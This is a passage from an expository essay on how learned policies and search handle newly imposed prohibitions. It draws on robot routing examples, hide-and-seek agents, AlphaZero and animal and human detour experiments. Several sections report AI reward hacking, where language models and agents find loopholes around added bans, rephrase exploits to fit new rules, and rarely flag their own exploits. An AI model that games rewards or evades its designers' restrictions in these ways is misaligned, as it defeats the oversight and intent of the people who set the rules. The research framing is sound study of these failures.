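| Learned workaround | Training included other closures, and the courtyard earned reward then | It goes through the courtyard straight away |

Stalling and compliance are both easy to misread. A stalled robot and a compliant one both fail to deliver the parcel, but the stalled one may set off north again as soon as the light changes. Compliance can also be shallow and may disappear if the next sign is a different colour.

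If the robot picks the courtyard 2% of the time regardless of the sign, it will get there after 50 tries on average, and an observer may think it has worked out a solution. Researchers have looked for failures of this kind by closing streets on the maps that route-planning networks had learned.

The learned workaround is the hardest case because it looks just like search on a single trial. The view would be hard to defend if a robot reliably took the best permitted route the first time it faced a kind of ban that training never covered, even though training had never rewarded such a detour.

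### Training as the searcher

The most serious difficulty for this view is that training is itself a search. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) describes it as a process that yields a sequence of candidate policies. Training can find a way around a penalty and store it in the weights, and the finished policy would then use that workaround without searching.

Training doesn't look for alternatives in the way a planner does, however. Suppose the parcel robot now has all three routes, and currently goes north 94.9% of the time, through the basement 5% and through the courtyard 0.1%. The rewards were 10, 3 and 6, but the designers have now added a penalty of 10 for going north, so the north corridor earns 0. A planner would go straight to the courtyard, the best permitted route. In the policy-gradient update, the expected push on each route's score is proportional to

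$$\pi(k)\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where $r_k$ is the route's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy, here $0.05 \times 3 + 0.001 \times 6 = 0.156$. The basement gets $0.05 \times 2.844 = 0.142$ and the courtyard $0.001 \times 5.844 = 0.006$. At first, then, training pushes the robot towards the worse route about 24 times as hard, simply because it already goes there more often.

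With enough further training, the robot would probably end up using the courtyard, but if the trainer stopped early, it would use the basement. A planner's nearest unblocked strategy is the one with the next-highest score, whereas in training it is more like the one the current policy is already most likely to try, because reward can't reinforce a route that the policy never tries.

### Hide-and-seek

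In the standard historical example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each time step, hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise. Seekers got the opposite. No agent earned anything for touching an object. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method, and each side kept learning to counter the other's strategies.

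| Episodes of training so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Near the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter |
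| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

An agent could ride a box because it could push itself along even when it was off the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps.

The seekers took roughly 270 million more episodes to get from locked ramps to riding boxes. This suggests that they didn't simply see the locked ramps and work out another way in, although the finished agents can give that impression. A planner with an accurate model of the game's physics might have found the trick within a few games. The researchers did not look for search inside the trained networks, so the study can't rule it out, but the new strategies clearly came mostly from training.

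The agents' skills were also narrow. Baker and colleagues reset the final layer of the trained networks and trained them on five new tasks in the same world. The networks did slightly better than untrained ones on most of the tasks. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than networks that had never played hide-and-seek, even though they had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. According to OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the agents could move objects precisely but could not use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of training. This is roughly what one would expect if the skill were a set of responses tied to the original game.

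The designers also penalized agents 10 points for going too far outside the play area. According to Packt Hub, OpenAI explained that without such a penalty, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. Packt Hub also lists a trick in which hiders exploited the physics to remove the ramps from the play area. The list doesn't give the order of events, so it's unclear whether the penalty had anything to do with this trick. If it did, the trick could be an example of the nearest unblocked strategy, since the penalty applied to agents leaving and not to ramps.

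### New exploits after each fix

Recent work on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, has tested what happens when someone keeps adding bans. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings governed by written rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations, but removed the amendments that regulators had later made to close loopholes. In one, a traveller scores points for reaching a destination cheaply. A known loophole is to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and get off at the stopover.

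A language model wrote plans, and a simulator scored them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a written rule against it to the model's prompt. Plans that broke any of these rules earned nothing. Liu and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, 61% of the real amendments matched a loophole the model had found.

With its weights frozen, the same model found 43% when the researchers gave it the growing list of rules, and 54% when they gave it no list and simply sampled many plans. Telling it about each new ban did not help it find ways around them, and its plans stayed close to what it would have written anyway. Updating the weights did help, which supports the idea that the search happens during training. However, sampling alone achieved most of the result, and on the invented rules in the other 40 settings, training from scratch did not beat the best alternative.

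Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20, which delayed the first successful loophole but left the share found roughly unchanged. In five settings they continued training for 100 rounds instead of 10. Scores levelled off early, but new loopholes kept appearing, and later plans often used the same basic trick in wording that fitted the latest rules. This is very close to the pattern Yudkowsky described, with training in place of a planner. However, the model wrote its plans in words and may have weighed some options as it wrote, so this isn't a clean case of training replacing a planner. The institutions were also simulated, so the results don't measure how often such loopholes would work in reality.

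*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks with tools, and found much more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero also writes out long reasoning before it answers, so the comparison can't distinguish exploits stored during training from exploits the model works out while reasoning.

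### Patching a system or teaching it from the patches

If a trained system can learn to get around bans, perhaps it can also learn what they have in common. Stuart Armstrong raised this possibility in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and they add a new ban each time. Armstrong suggests giving the robot these bans as examples from which to infer the general rule, which is presumably not to break vases.

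The harder version uses bans that have less in common. The designers tell the robot not to break vases, vacuum the cat, put bleach on paintings or obey drunk people. Armstrong asks, without answering, whether it could then infer that it shouldn't imprison small children, and whether it could do so without learning to manipulate the humans who supply the examples.

One commenter was hopeful that a network would learn not to break vases, because gradient descent tends to find simple functions first and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this tendency helps only when the intended rule is also the simplest one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards may be that they come from button presses.

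*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a language model that had learned to exploit a loophole in a coding task. The researchers subtracted a fixed penalty whenever they detected the exploit during training. Reward hacking also became rarer on two sets of coding problems outside that task. On HumanEval the rate dropped from 38% to 15%, and on LeetCodeDataset it dropped from 14% to 3%. Applying the penalty required some information about whether the model had really solved the problem, which designers often lack.

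Baldo and colleagues report a less encouraging case. After they retrained their reward model, the policy still exploited it, mostly through different habits. Their method was nearly the one Armstrong proposed, except that they retrained the reward model instead of the policy. Each new comparison paired a good reply that had none of the known habits with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. The retrained model predicted human preferences in general about as accurately as before (78.6%, compared with 78.5%).

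These results are compatible. Hacking one coding problem is probably a lot like hacking another, so the penalty in *Countdown-Code* only had to generalize to similar hacks. Baldo and colleagues needed their reward model to generalize from one kind of bad behavior to quite different kinds. Two experiments are not many, but so far learned patches seem to cover new instances of a known exploit much better than new kinds of exploit.

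Policies can also generalize in unwanted ways. Liu and colleagues took models trained only on the real regulations and tested them on invented rules they had never seen. The best of these models found a larger share of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the invented rules, by over 15 percentage points. A policy can therefore apply a learned workaround to a new rule, provided the rule has the same kinds of gap as the ones in training. When the researchers asked the model whether its own loopholes were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of them.

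## The view that capable systems combine learned policies with search

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to use learned responses for most decisions and to search where those responses aren't good enough. In Conjecture's version of his post, Millidge predicts that near-term general AI will most likely have a "primarily amortized hybrid architecture", though he describes himself as highly uncertain. His reasons are that learned answers require much less computation at run time and that people seem to work this way too. He also points out that engineers decided in advance which parts of the 2022 hybrids to train and when those systems would search, whereas people switch between habit and planning as they need to.

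*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a summary of Millidge's distinction by a writer who goes by DragonGod, places direct and amortized optimization at two ends of a spectrum, with sophisticated systems, including humans, somewhere between them. This seems more accurate than treating them as separate categories, but knowing where a system falls on the spectrum is little help in predicting how it will respond to a ban. For example, two robots could each compare 50 routes before every delivery, but if only one had a map showing that a corridor was closed, only that robot would avoid the corridor.

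It is also hard to tell from a network's design where on the spectrum it must lie. One commenter told Millidge that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization needs, and added that language models' skill at imitating goal-directed people suggests that something close to search happens within a forward pass. Another reader replied that training on such a scale could have produced heuristics that look goal-directed without any search. The models' behaviour is consistent with both explanations.

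There is no such doubt about programs whose search people wrote by hand. The best-known hybrids are of this kind.

### How AlphaZero combines a policy with search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network has two outputs. For a position $s$, the policy output gives each legal move $a$ a probability $P(s,a)$, and the value output estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program can play from the policy output alone, though less well than with search.

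AlphaZero searches by running many simulations from the current position. Each one follows a path of moves through the tree of positions explored so far until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates this position once, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the average value of every move on the path. Earlier tree-search programs typically estimated a position's value with a rollout, which plays the game to the end using quick, partly random moves. AlphaZero replaces the rollout with the network's value output, which takes a single forward pass.

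At each position on the path, the program picks the move

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + U(s,a)\,\big], \qquad U(s,a) = c\,\sqrt{N(s)}\;\frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move $a$, and $N(s,a)$ is their number. The total for all moves from this position is $N(s)$. The second term, $U(s,a)$, is a bonus, scaled by $c$, for moves that the policy output favours and the search has rarely tried. In AlphaZero, $c$ grows slowly, but it is fixed here for simplicity.

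Suppose there are three legal moves, the program has run 16 simulations, and $c = 1.5$. The bonus is then $1.5 \times 4 \times P/(1+N)$, or $6P/(1+N)$.

| Move | Probability $P$ | Simulations $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The next simulation goes to C. The network gave C the lowest probability, but C's only simulation so far went well and the search has barely explored it. If the new simulation finds a strong reply for the opponent and returns −0.3, C's average falls to 0 and its total to about 0.21. The simulation after that goes to A.

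In competitive play, the program makes the move with the most visits once the simulations finish. It sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest, so the search never explores them. Programmers could ban other moves in the same way without retraining.

### How search results become habits

AlphaZero also trains its network on the results of its own searches. Suppose that after 800 simulations the visits are 480 for A, 80 for B and 240 for C. The shares, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, become the target $\pi$ for the policy output, and training reduces

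$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log P(s,a)$$

which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the shares. The network had given C a probability of 0.1, so training pushes it towards 0.3. The value output learns from how the game actually ended. In later games, the network will favour C in similar positions before any search begins, and the next search can spend its simulations on deeper questions.

DragonGod writes that the learned policy and the planner in a hybrid system improve each other, because the policy gives the planner a good starting point and planning produces better data for the policy. A commenter on Conjecture's version suggested doing something similar with language models by training the model on the answers that rejection sampling keeps.

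A system trained like this can learn to do without search what it first did by searching. Suppose the parcel robot first encounters a closed corridor while its search is switched on. It finds a route through the courtyard, and its engineers then train the policy on that search. At the next closure, the robot can take the courtyard route after a single forward pass, as a learned workaround.

A policy network can also learn a ban imposed on its search. If programmers block a move in the search during training, the move gets no visits, so its target probability is zero and the network learns not to propose it. The network may then avoid the move even without search, at least in positions like those in training. A ban added to the search after training doesn't change the network, so it works only while the search enforces it.

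### Where learning and search can meet

AlphaZero is only one way to combine learned policies with search, and the four-cell classification by Millidge and colleagues helps to show others. Soft actor-critic, a common model-free algorithm, trains a network that maps each state to a distribution over single actions, so it is an amortized policy. The iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), from control theory, directly optimizes a policy for the current state. It approximates the system's motion as linear and the cost as quadratic, solves this simpler problem to get a control rule, and repeats.

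The cross-entropy method (CEM) optimizes whole plans directly. It samples many sequences of actions, uses a transition model to predict where each leads, keeps the best, and shifts its sampling towards them for the next round. A related method, model-predictive path-integral control (MPPI), weights each sequence by the exponential of its reward instead of applying a cutoff. If three plans earn 3, 2 and 0 and the cutoff is 1, CEM counts the first two equally and drops the last, while MPPI gives the three plans weights of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

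The cell for amortized plans was nearly empty, and Millidge and colleagues suggested filling it by training networks with policy gradients. They also proposed combining methods from different cells. A system could start with its learned policy's answer and refine it for the current state when that answer is likely to be poor, or it could use learned plans by default and plan online only where necessary. Later research has developed some of these ideas, mostly by training the optimization process itself.

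### Learning to improve an action

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, trained a network to correct its own answer repeatedly before acting. An ordinary policy network for a robot takes the state $s$ and outputs $\lambda$, the mean and spread of a distribution over motor commands:

$$\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(s)$$

The iterative version also receives its current answer and the gradient of an objective $J$, which shows how small changes to $\lambda$ would change the estimated reward:

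$$\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(s, \lambda, \nabla_\lambda J)$$

The network applies this update several times before acting, and it learns how to use the gradient instead of following a fixed rule. Marino and colleagues found that it performed better than single-pass policies on standard simulated-robot tasks.

Extra optimization seems to help mostly during training, when an agent that misses the best actions collects worse data. In one state of a simulated hopping robot, the single-pass policy chose an action far from the optimum, yet the loss in the objective was fairly small. Marino and colleagues report that such poor estimates have only a minor effect on a trained policy's measured performance. This counts somewhat against the hybrid view, since it suggests that a well-trained policy has little to gain from extra optimization in familiar tasks.

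A single-pass network can't adjust if the objective changes after training, whereas the iterative network takes the gradient of the current objective as input. In the hopping example, it came close to the best action under a value estimator it had not been trained with. A ban expressed as a penalty in $J$ could affect its updates in the same way. However, a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, so small corrections may never reach the nearest good permitted action if it lies beyond a range of bad ones. Starting from several random points helps, and for a simulated four-legged robot this let the method find two separate regions of good actions.

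Stronger optimization also makes errors in the objective more harmful. The learned value estimates are sometimes too high, and an iterative optimizer is better at finding actions whose values are overestimated. Marino and colleagues used two value networks and scored each action by the mean of the two estimates minus $\beta$ times their standard deviation, which lowers the score when the estimates disagree. With estimates of 10 and 6, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so the usual setting, $\beta = 1$, gives 6, the lower of the two estimates. Marino and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.5, which gives 3, and found that this reduced the overestimation and made training more stable.

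### Learning to revise a whole plan

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, applied the same idea to sequences of actions. Their system, RP1, uses a learned world model to predict, in compressed form, what the camera image will look like after a series of actions. A second network, the critic, estimates how many steps then remain to the goal. RP1 starts with a blank plan, predicts where it leads, and passes the plan, the critic's estimate and the gradient of that estimate to a learned planner. The planner outputs a changed plan, and the cycle repeats. The planner receives information about the particular task only through the estimate and its gradient, so it must learn how to improve plans instead of which actions suit which state.

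RP1 uses 9 predicted rollouts per decision, while CEM uses 9,000. The table gives success rates with one of the two world models Sommer and Schilling tested.

| Task | RP1 | CEM, judging plans by distance | CEM, judging plans with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point in two connected rooms, 100 steps away | 99.3% | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| Move a robot arm to a precise position | 95.3% | 80.3% | 63.3% |
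| Move a cube, with the goal 25 steps away | 92.7% | 74.0% | 80.0% |

A robot that does nothing succeeds on the cube task 56% of the time, so the scores make the methods look closer than they are. RP1 gains 83% of the remaining 44 percentage points, and CEM with the critic gains about 55%. RP1 also plans 13 times as fast as CEM with the critic, or 67 times as fast when 50 planners share a processor. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in rollouts because the processor can run many of CEM's rollouts at once.

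The two-room task is the most relevant to rerouting. A goal just behind the wall is close in space, but the agent has to go through the doorway to reach it. A search that scores plans by distance in the world model's compressed representation can do badly no matter how many plans it tries. With one world model, replacing distance with the critic raised CEM's success rate from 13.3% to 73.0%. Results with the other world model complicate this explanation, because the critic slightly lowered CEM's success rate at the same range, from 52.0% to 49.3%, while RP1 still reached 94.0%.

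RP1 improved with up to eight refinement steps, but more made no noticeable difference. Errors in the world model also limited it. In failed attempts to move the cube, Sommer and Schilling found that the model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. Better planning can't fix such an error and may favour plans that depend on it. They retrained the world model on the planner's attempts, including failures, and then retrained the planner. This raised the share of available improvement that RP1 achieved from 83% to 89% with one world model and from 67% to 85% with the other.

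RP1 shows that a learned search method can outperform a handwritten one with far less computation. Sommer and Schilling did not compare it with amortized policies trained on the same critic, so their results don't yet show that search outperforms those policies. They also did not test it with actions banned after training. The planner needs retraining for each new world model and planning distance.

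### Learning when to compute more

Millidge points out that people plan more when a task is new, which suggests that a system should also decide how long to work on each choice. Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained policies to do this in *Learning When to Think*. Their network encodes the state, then passes the result through the same block of layers up to eight times. After each pass, a small output called a halting head gives the probability of stopping. If the probabilities after the first two passes are $h_1$ and $h_2$, the chance of stopping after exactly two is $(1-h_1)h_2$. Reinforcement learning treats the action and the number of passes as one decision, and a small penalty discourages unnecessary passes.

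They also prove that adjusting computation to the state can help when only some states need it. Suppose 90% of states need one pass and 10% need eight. An ideal system that identifies the hard states uses 1.7 passes on average and loses no reward. Any schedule with the same average that ignores the state must lose reward on the hard ones. The proof assumes the system can already identify the hard states, but under an unfamiliar ban it would have to learn which states those are.

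Across twelve tasks, the trained policies used 3.3 passes on average. They earned more reward than a policy using the best fixed number of passes on seven tasks, tied on one and earned less on four, though only three of the seven leads were statistically significant. Salla and Stepputtis then forced the policies to act after one pass on the decisions where they normally used the most. On the nine tasks where the method had beaten a fixed policy tuned for up to eight passes, average reward fell by 0.089, compared with 0.043 when the same number of randomly chosen decisions were limited to one pass. Most of that gap arose because the first test removed more passes. When both tests removed the same number, the gap was 0.012.

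Two of the failures fit poorly with the hybrid view. One task was stacking blocks with a rare misalignment, which seems like a surprise that extra passes should help with. But the best policy used a single pass, and adding adaptive stopping changed the reward by only 0.002. In a grid world of four connected rooms, Salla and Stepputtis tried twenty training settings, and in all of them the adaptive policy did worse than a fixed policy with a similar average number of passes.

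These results are only indirect evidence about search, however, because a network could use more computation without searching more. The repeated block refines one representation of the state without using a transition model, and nothing in the design makes it compare alternative actions.

### What the view predicts at a novel prohibition

If capable systems combine a learned policy with search, they should get better at finding ways around a new ban when they spend more run-time computation on search, and when the policy gives some weight to good alternatives. AlphaZero's formula shows how these two factors interact.

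The parcel robot goes north 94.9% of the time, through the basement 5% and through the courtyard 0.1%. If it uses AlphaZero's search and the north corridor is blocked, the rescaled probabilities are 98% for the basement and 2% for the courtyard. In this example, the basement is worth 0.3 and the courtyard 0.6, an untried route counts as 0, and $c = 1.5$. If the first simulation goes to the basement, the search tries the basement 191 times before it tries the courtyard. If the network had instead given the basement 80% and the courtyard 20%, the search would try the courtyard after six simulations of the basement. With 50 simulations, the first robot would take the basement and the second the courtyard. With 1,000, both would take the courtyard.

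Neither a purely amortized policy nor an exhaustive planner would behave like this, because the policy does no more computation when given more time and the planner doesn't depend on learned proposals. A commenter on Conjecture's version attributes strong planning mainly to computation, but adds that good proposals make it easier to discard bad branches early. The commenter also says that nobody yet has a good model of how to divide a fixed budget between learned responses and search. Millidge regards a language model's chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimization, so on his account the prediction should extend to models that write out their reasoning.

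The prediction also depends on the ban applying to the part of the system that evaluates plans. In the example, the program removed the north corridor from the list of routes before the search began. If instead the robot's transition model still showed the corridor as open and its objective included no penalty for using it, more simulations would make the robot more likely to go north.

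## Why getting around a new prohibition takes search, and when it does not

A stored response reflects the world as it was during training. After a ban, some actions no longer lead where they used to, so a system has to work out where they lead now or keep acting on outdated results. This is the main argument that getting around a new prohibition takes search. A map with six streets is small enough to check in full.

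### One closed street

Suppose the parcel robot works in a town with six two-way streets: S–A, A–B, B–G, A–C, C–D and D–G. It must get from S to G, and it receives a penalty of 1 for each street it drives along. The total penalty is 3 for the route S–A–B–G and 4 for the route S–A–C–D–G.

Training has left the robot with a stored value for each choice at each junction, which is minus the cost of the cheapest way to finish after making that choice. At A, going to B is worth −2 and going to C is worth −3. The value of a junction is the value of its best choice, so the stored values satisfy

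$$V(s) = \max_{a}\,\big[-1 + V(s_a)\big], \qquad V(G) = 0$$

where $s_a$ is the junction that street $a$ leads to. This is a simple case of the Bellman equation, on which most of reinforcement learning rests.

Now roadworks close B–G. At A, the robot compares −2 with −3 and goes to B. It can't drive on, so it returns to A, the only junction B still connects to. The stored values at A haven't changed, so it goes to B again, and it repeats this until its battery runs out.

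A planner with a map removes B–G and applies the equation again, working back from G.

| Junction | Stored value | Correct value after the closure |
|---|---|---|
| S | −3 | −4 |
| A | −2 | −3 |
| B | −1 | −4 |
| C | −2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −1 |

From A, the route through B would now have a length of 5, because the robot would have to come back, while the route through C has a length of 3. The planner chooses the route through C, so the robot never visits B.

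The robot could get this right at A by recomputing only B's value and keeping all the other stored values. The only street left at B leads back to A, which has a stored value of −2, so B is now worth −3. Going to B therefore has an estimated value of −4, and the robot takes C. The true value is −5, but −4 is low enough to change the choice.

One step of recomputation works here because the closed street is next to B and the detour is short. If the route from A through C had length 5, the robot would still choose the route through B, which it would estimate at 4. The estimate for B would be too low because it relies on the old value of A, which was computed with B–G open.

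One step also fails when the fork is further from the closed street. If each route has one more junction, the short one from A runs through B and E to G, and the long one runs through C, D and F. At A, the stored values are −3 through B and −4 through C. This time the roadworks close E–G. If the robot recomputes only the value of B, it uses E's stored value of −1 and gets the same result as before. It has to recompute E first, which falls to −3, and then B, which falls to −4. Only then does the value at A of going through B fall to −5, below the −4 for going through C. With ten junctions between the fork and the closed street, the robot would have to recompute ten values in the right order, and more if the detour were long.

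### Why stored values go out of date

The value of a junction depends on the values of the junctions that follow it. A ban changes what an action leads to, so it makes the stored value wrong at every junction whose best route used that action (B, A and S in the table). The robot may detect the closure only at B, but it makes the important choice at A.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes the same weakness in model-free learning generally, which has to relearn its policy when an environment's dynamics change. A trained network doesn't usually store a table of values, but its weights, which were set while B–G was open, serve the same purpose if they encode which action worked best in each situation.

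To choose well the first time, the robot needs a transition model that it can correct for the ban, and it needs to use the corrected model to compare its options. This comparison is search, even when there are only two options and the robot looks just one junction ahead.

### Rats in front of a barrier

In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested whether animals do this, using a maze with three paths from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared their last stretch before the food.

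*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes a computer simulation of the experiment. In the first 12 trials the maze was open, and the simulated animals came to prefer path 1. In the next 156 trials, spread over 13 days, a block closed path 1 before the point where it joined path 2. Paths 2 and 3 were still available, so path 2 was the best alternative. On day 15 the block stood on the stretch shared by paths 1 and 2, closing both.

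A rat that had only learned to take path 2 whenever path 1 was closed would run into the same block again. Tolman and Honzik's rats mostly went back and took path 3. The simulated animals, which learned the maze's layout and planned routes over it, made similar choices on average. Planning could therefore produce the rats' behaviour, but this doesn't show that the rats were planning.

Some caution is warranted about the whole family of experiments. In a later study, Tolman and two colleagues reported that rats whose usual path was blocked could pick a shortcut to the food in a maze with many radiating arms. Kim (2022) reviewed the follow-ups in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* and found several failed replications, which, as far as Kim knows, psychology textbooks have never mentioned.

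Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, can retain useful knowledge of a place but be unable to use it to choose the best detour around a barrier. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* describes an experiment by Winocur and colleagues, who damaged the hippocampus in rats that had learned an environment two weeks earlier. When a barrier closed the usual route, healthy rats readily switched to the next best one, while the injured rats often made errors that persisted for many days. The injured rats still moved purposefully towards the goal, and they did much better than rats that first saw the environment after the injury.

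### Making the reward worthless

Outcome devaluation is a more common test of whether an animal takes account of what its actions lead to. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a version in which rats learned two actions, one for grain pellets and the other for sucrose pellets. The rats then had an hour to eat as much as they liked of one kind. Immediately afterwards, they spent ten minutes in a cage where they could perform both actions but neither produced food.

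A rat that connects each action with its pellet should now do less of the action that earned the food it is tired of. A rat acting on a stored value should keep doing it as often, because that value was learned when the rat was hungry for both foods. The experimenters gave no food during the test so that the rats couldn't learn the new value by trying the actions. They later repeated the procedure with the other food, so that each rat served as its own comparison.

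*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports that mice with limited training passed a similar test, pressing a lever less often after drinking their fill of the flavour it delivered. Long training does not always turn such actions into habits, although psychologists have generally expected it to. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed one lever for alcohol were, as a group, still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, but individual rats varied.

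The test has an important limitation when applied to bans, because it changes only the value of the pellet, and pressing the lever still produces the same pellet. Closing a street blocks the route without changing the value of arriving. A system could therefore handle a change in value well and still fail at the closed street.

### A stored map of expected futures

In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed the *successor representation*, which stores how often a system can expect to visit each future state if it starts in a given state and follows its usual policy. The system separately stores how much each state is worth. To evaluate a choice, it multiplies each state's expected visits by its value and adds up the results, so it doesn't have to trace the route step by step.

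*Reward Bases* gives the derivation. Let $T$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the current policy, let $r$ be the list of rewards, and let $\gamma$ be a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The values are then

$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \cdots = \big(I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots\big)\,r = M r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $r$ unchanged. The system stores $M$. If the rewards change, it multiplies the same $M$ by the new $r$, and every value is correct at once for the current policy. But if someone closes a street, $T$ changes. $T$ appears in every term of $M$ except the first, so the stored $M$ is wrong, and correcting it takes either new experience or a fresh calculation from a transition model.

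The six-street map makes the difference concrete. Suppose that for each choice at A the robot stores the streets it expects to use.

| Choice at A | Streets the robot expects to use | Normal cost | Cost with a fine of 10 on B–G | Estimated cost with B–G closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A–B, B–G | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| C | A–C, C–D, D–G | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the council enforces a ban on B–G with a fine, the robot adds 10 to the cost of that street and takes C on its first trip. If the council puts up a barrier instead, the robot still expects to get through B–G at a cost of 1, so it goes back and forth between A and B as before. This robot can therefore get around a ban without recomputing routes only if the ban changes a street's cost rather than where the street leads.

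Even with a fine, the robot can choose the wrong road earlier in the route, because its stored streets are the ones the old policy would take. Suppose another road runs straight from S to G and costs 6. The stored route from S through A continues through B and costs 13 with the fine, so the robot takes the direct road, although going through A and then C would cost only 4.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices based on stored predictions can look like planning even though the learning behind them is close to model-free. Many earlier experiments changed only rewards, so their results are consistent with either planning or stored predictions.

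### Swapping rewards and swapping routes

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested people with both kinds of change. In the first experiment, people watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. After learning which sequence had the larger reward, they saw only the middle and final pictures, with one change. In some games, the final pictures had swapped rewards. In others, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. People then said which starting picture they preferred.

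The starting pictures never appeared in the second phase, so people had to combine what they had just seen with what they remembered. Suppose picture 1 originally leads to 10 points and picture 2 to 1 point. Either swap reverses this. Three kinds of learner would value the starting pictures as follows.

| Learner | After the rewards swap | After the transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
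| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Planner with an updated transition model | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

Momennejad and colleagues analysed 58 people, each of whom played 20 games: eight with swapped rewards, eight with swapped transitions and four with no change. Preferences shifted more after reward swaps than after transition swaps (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), but they shifted much more after transition swaps than in games with no change (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). People took longest to answer after the transitions had changed, as one would expect if some of them were recomputing.

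In the second experiment, people moved through the rooms of a castle and chose doors to reach a reward. Momennejad and colleagues excluded 27 of the 115 people who had not learned the best choices in at least one condition. The other 88 were less likely to correct their first choice after a change in the available doors than after a change in rewards. Their odds of switching were about 45% as high (regression estimate −0.80).

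The same pattern would appear if people were pure planners who learned about rewards faster than about doors, but another condition in the castle experiment makes this unlikely. In that condition, a large new reward appeared behind a door that people had not been choosing. This changed the best door in the second room but left every route the same. A successor representation fails here for the same reason that the robot at S takes the road for 6. People did about as badly as when the doors changed, and their odds of switching were about half those for an ordinary change in rewards.

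A mixture of the successor representation and planning fit best, so the results support the hybrid view of people, though with a more flexible kind of habit than a stored action. This result may not hold in every task. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* tested successor representations on people learning a small maze within arm's reach, and found that mixtures of planning with ordinary model-free learning explained their choices better. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) report in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that how people acquire a successor representation remains unclear.

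### What an agent must know to adapt

The experiments suggest that a system needs a transition model to cope with changed transitions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It considers an agent that makes one decision to maximize some measure of success. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's *regret* is how much worse it does on average than the best policy for the changed environment.

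They showed that if the agent's regret is low for a large enough set of such changes, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model. A causal model represents which things in the environment influence which others and how strongly. The reconstructed model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and when regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

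The proof works by mixing interventions in different proportions and finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. A simple example shows why this reveals what the agent knows. A dispatcher sends a van either by the river road, which earns 10 if it is open and 0 if it is flooded, or by the hill road, which always earns 4. The river road never floods in dry weather, but when it rains, it floods with probability $p$. If the probability of rain is $q$, the river road earns $10(1 - qp)$ on average, and the two roads are equally good when $qp = 0.6$. If an optimal dispatcher switches to the hill road when $q$ rises above 0.75, an observer can infer from that choice that $p$ is 0.8.

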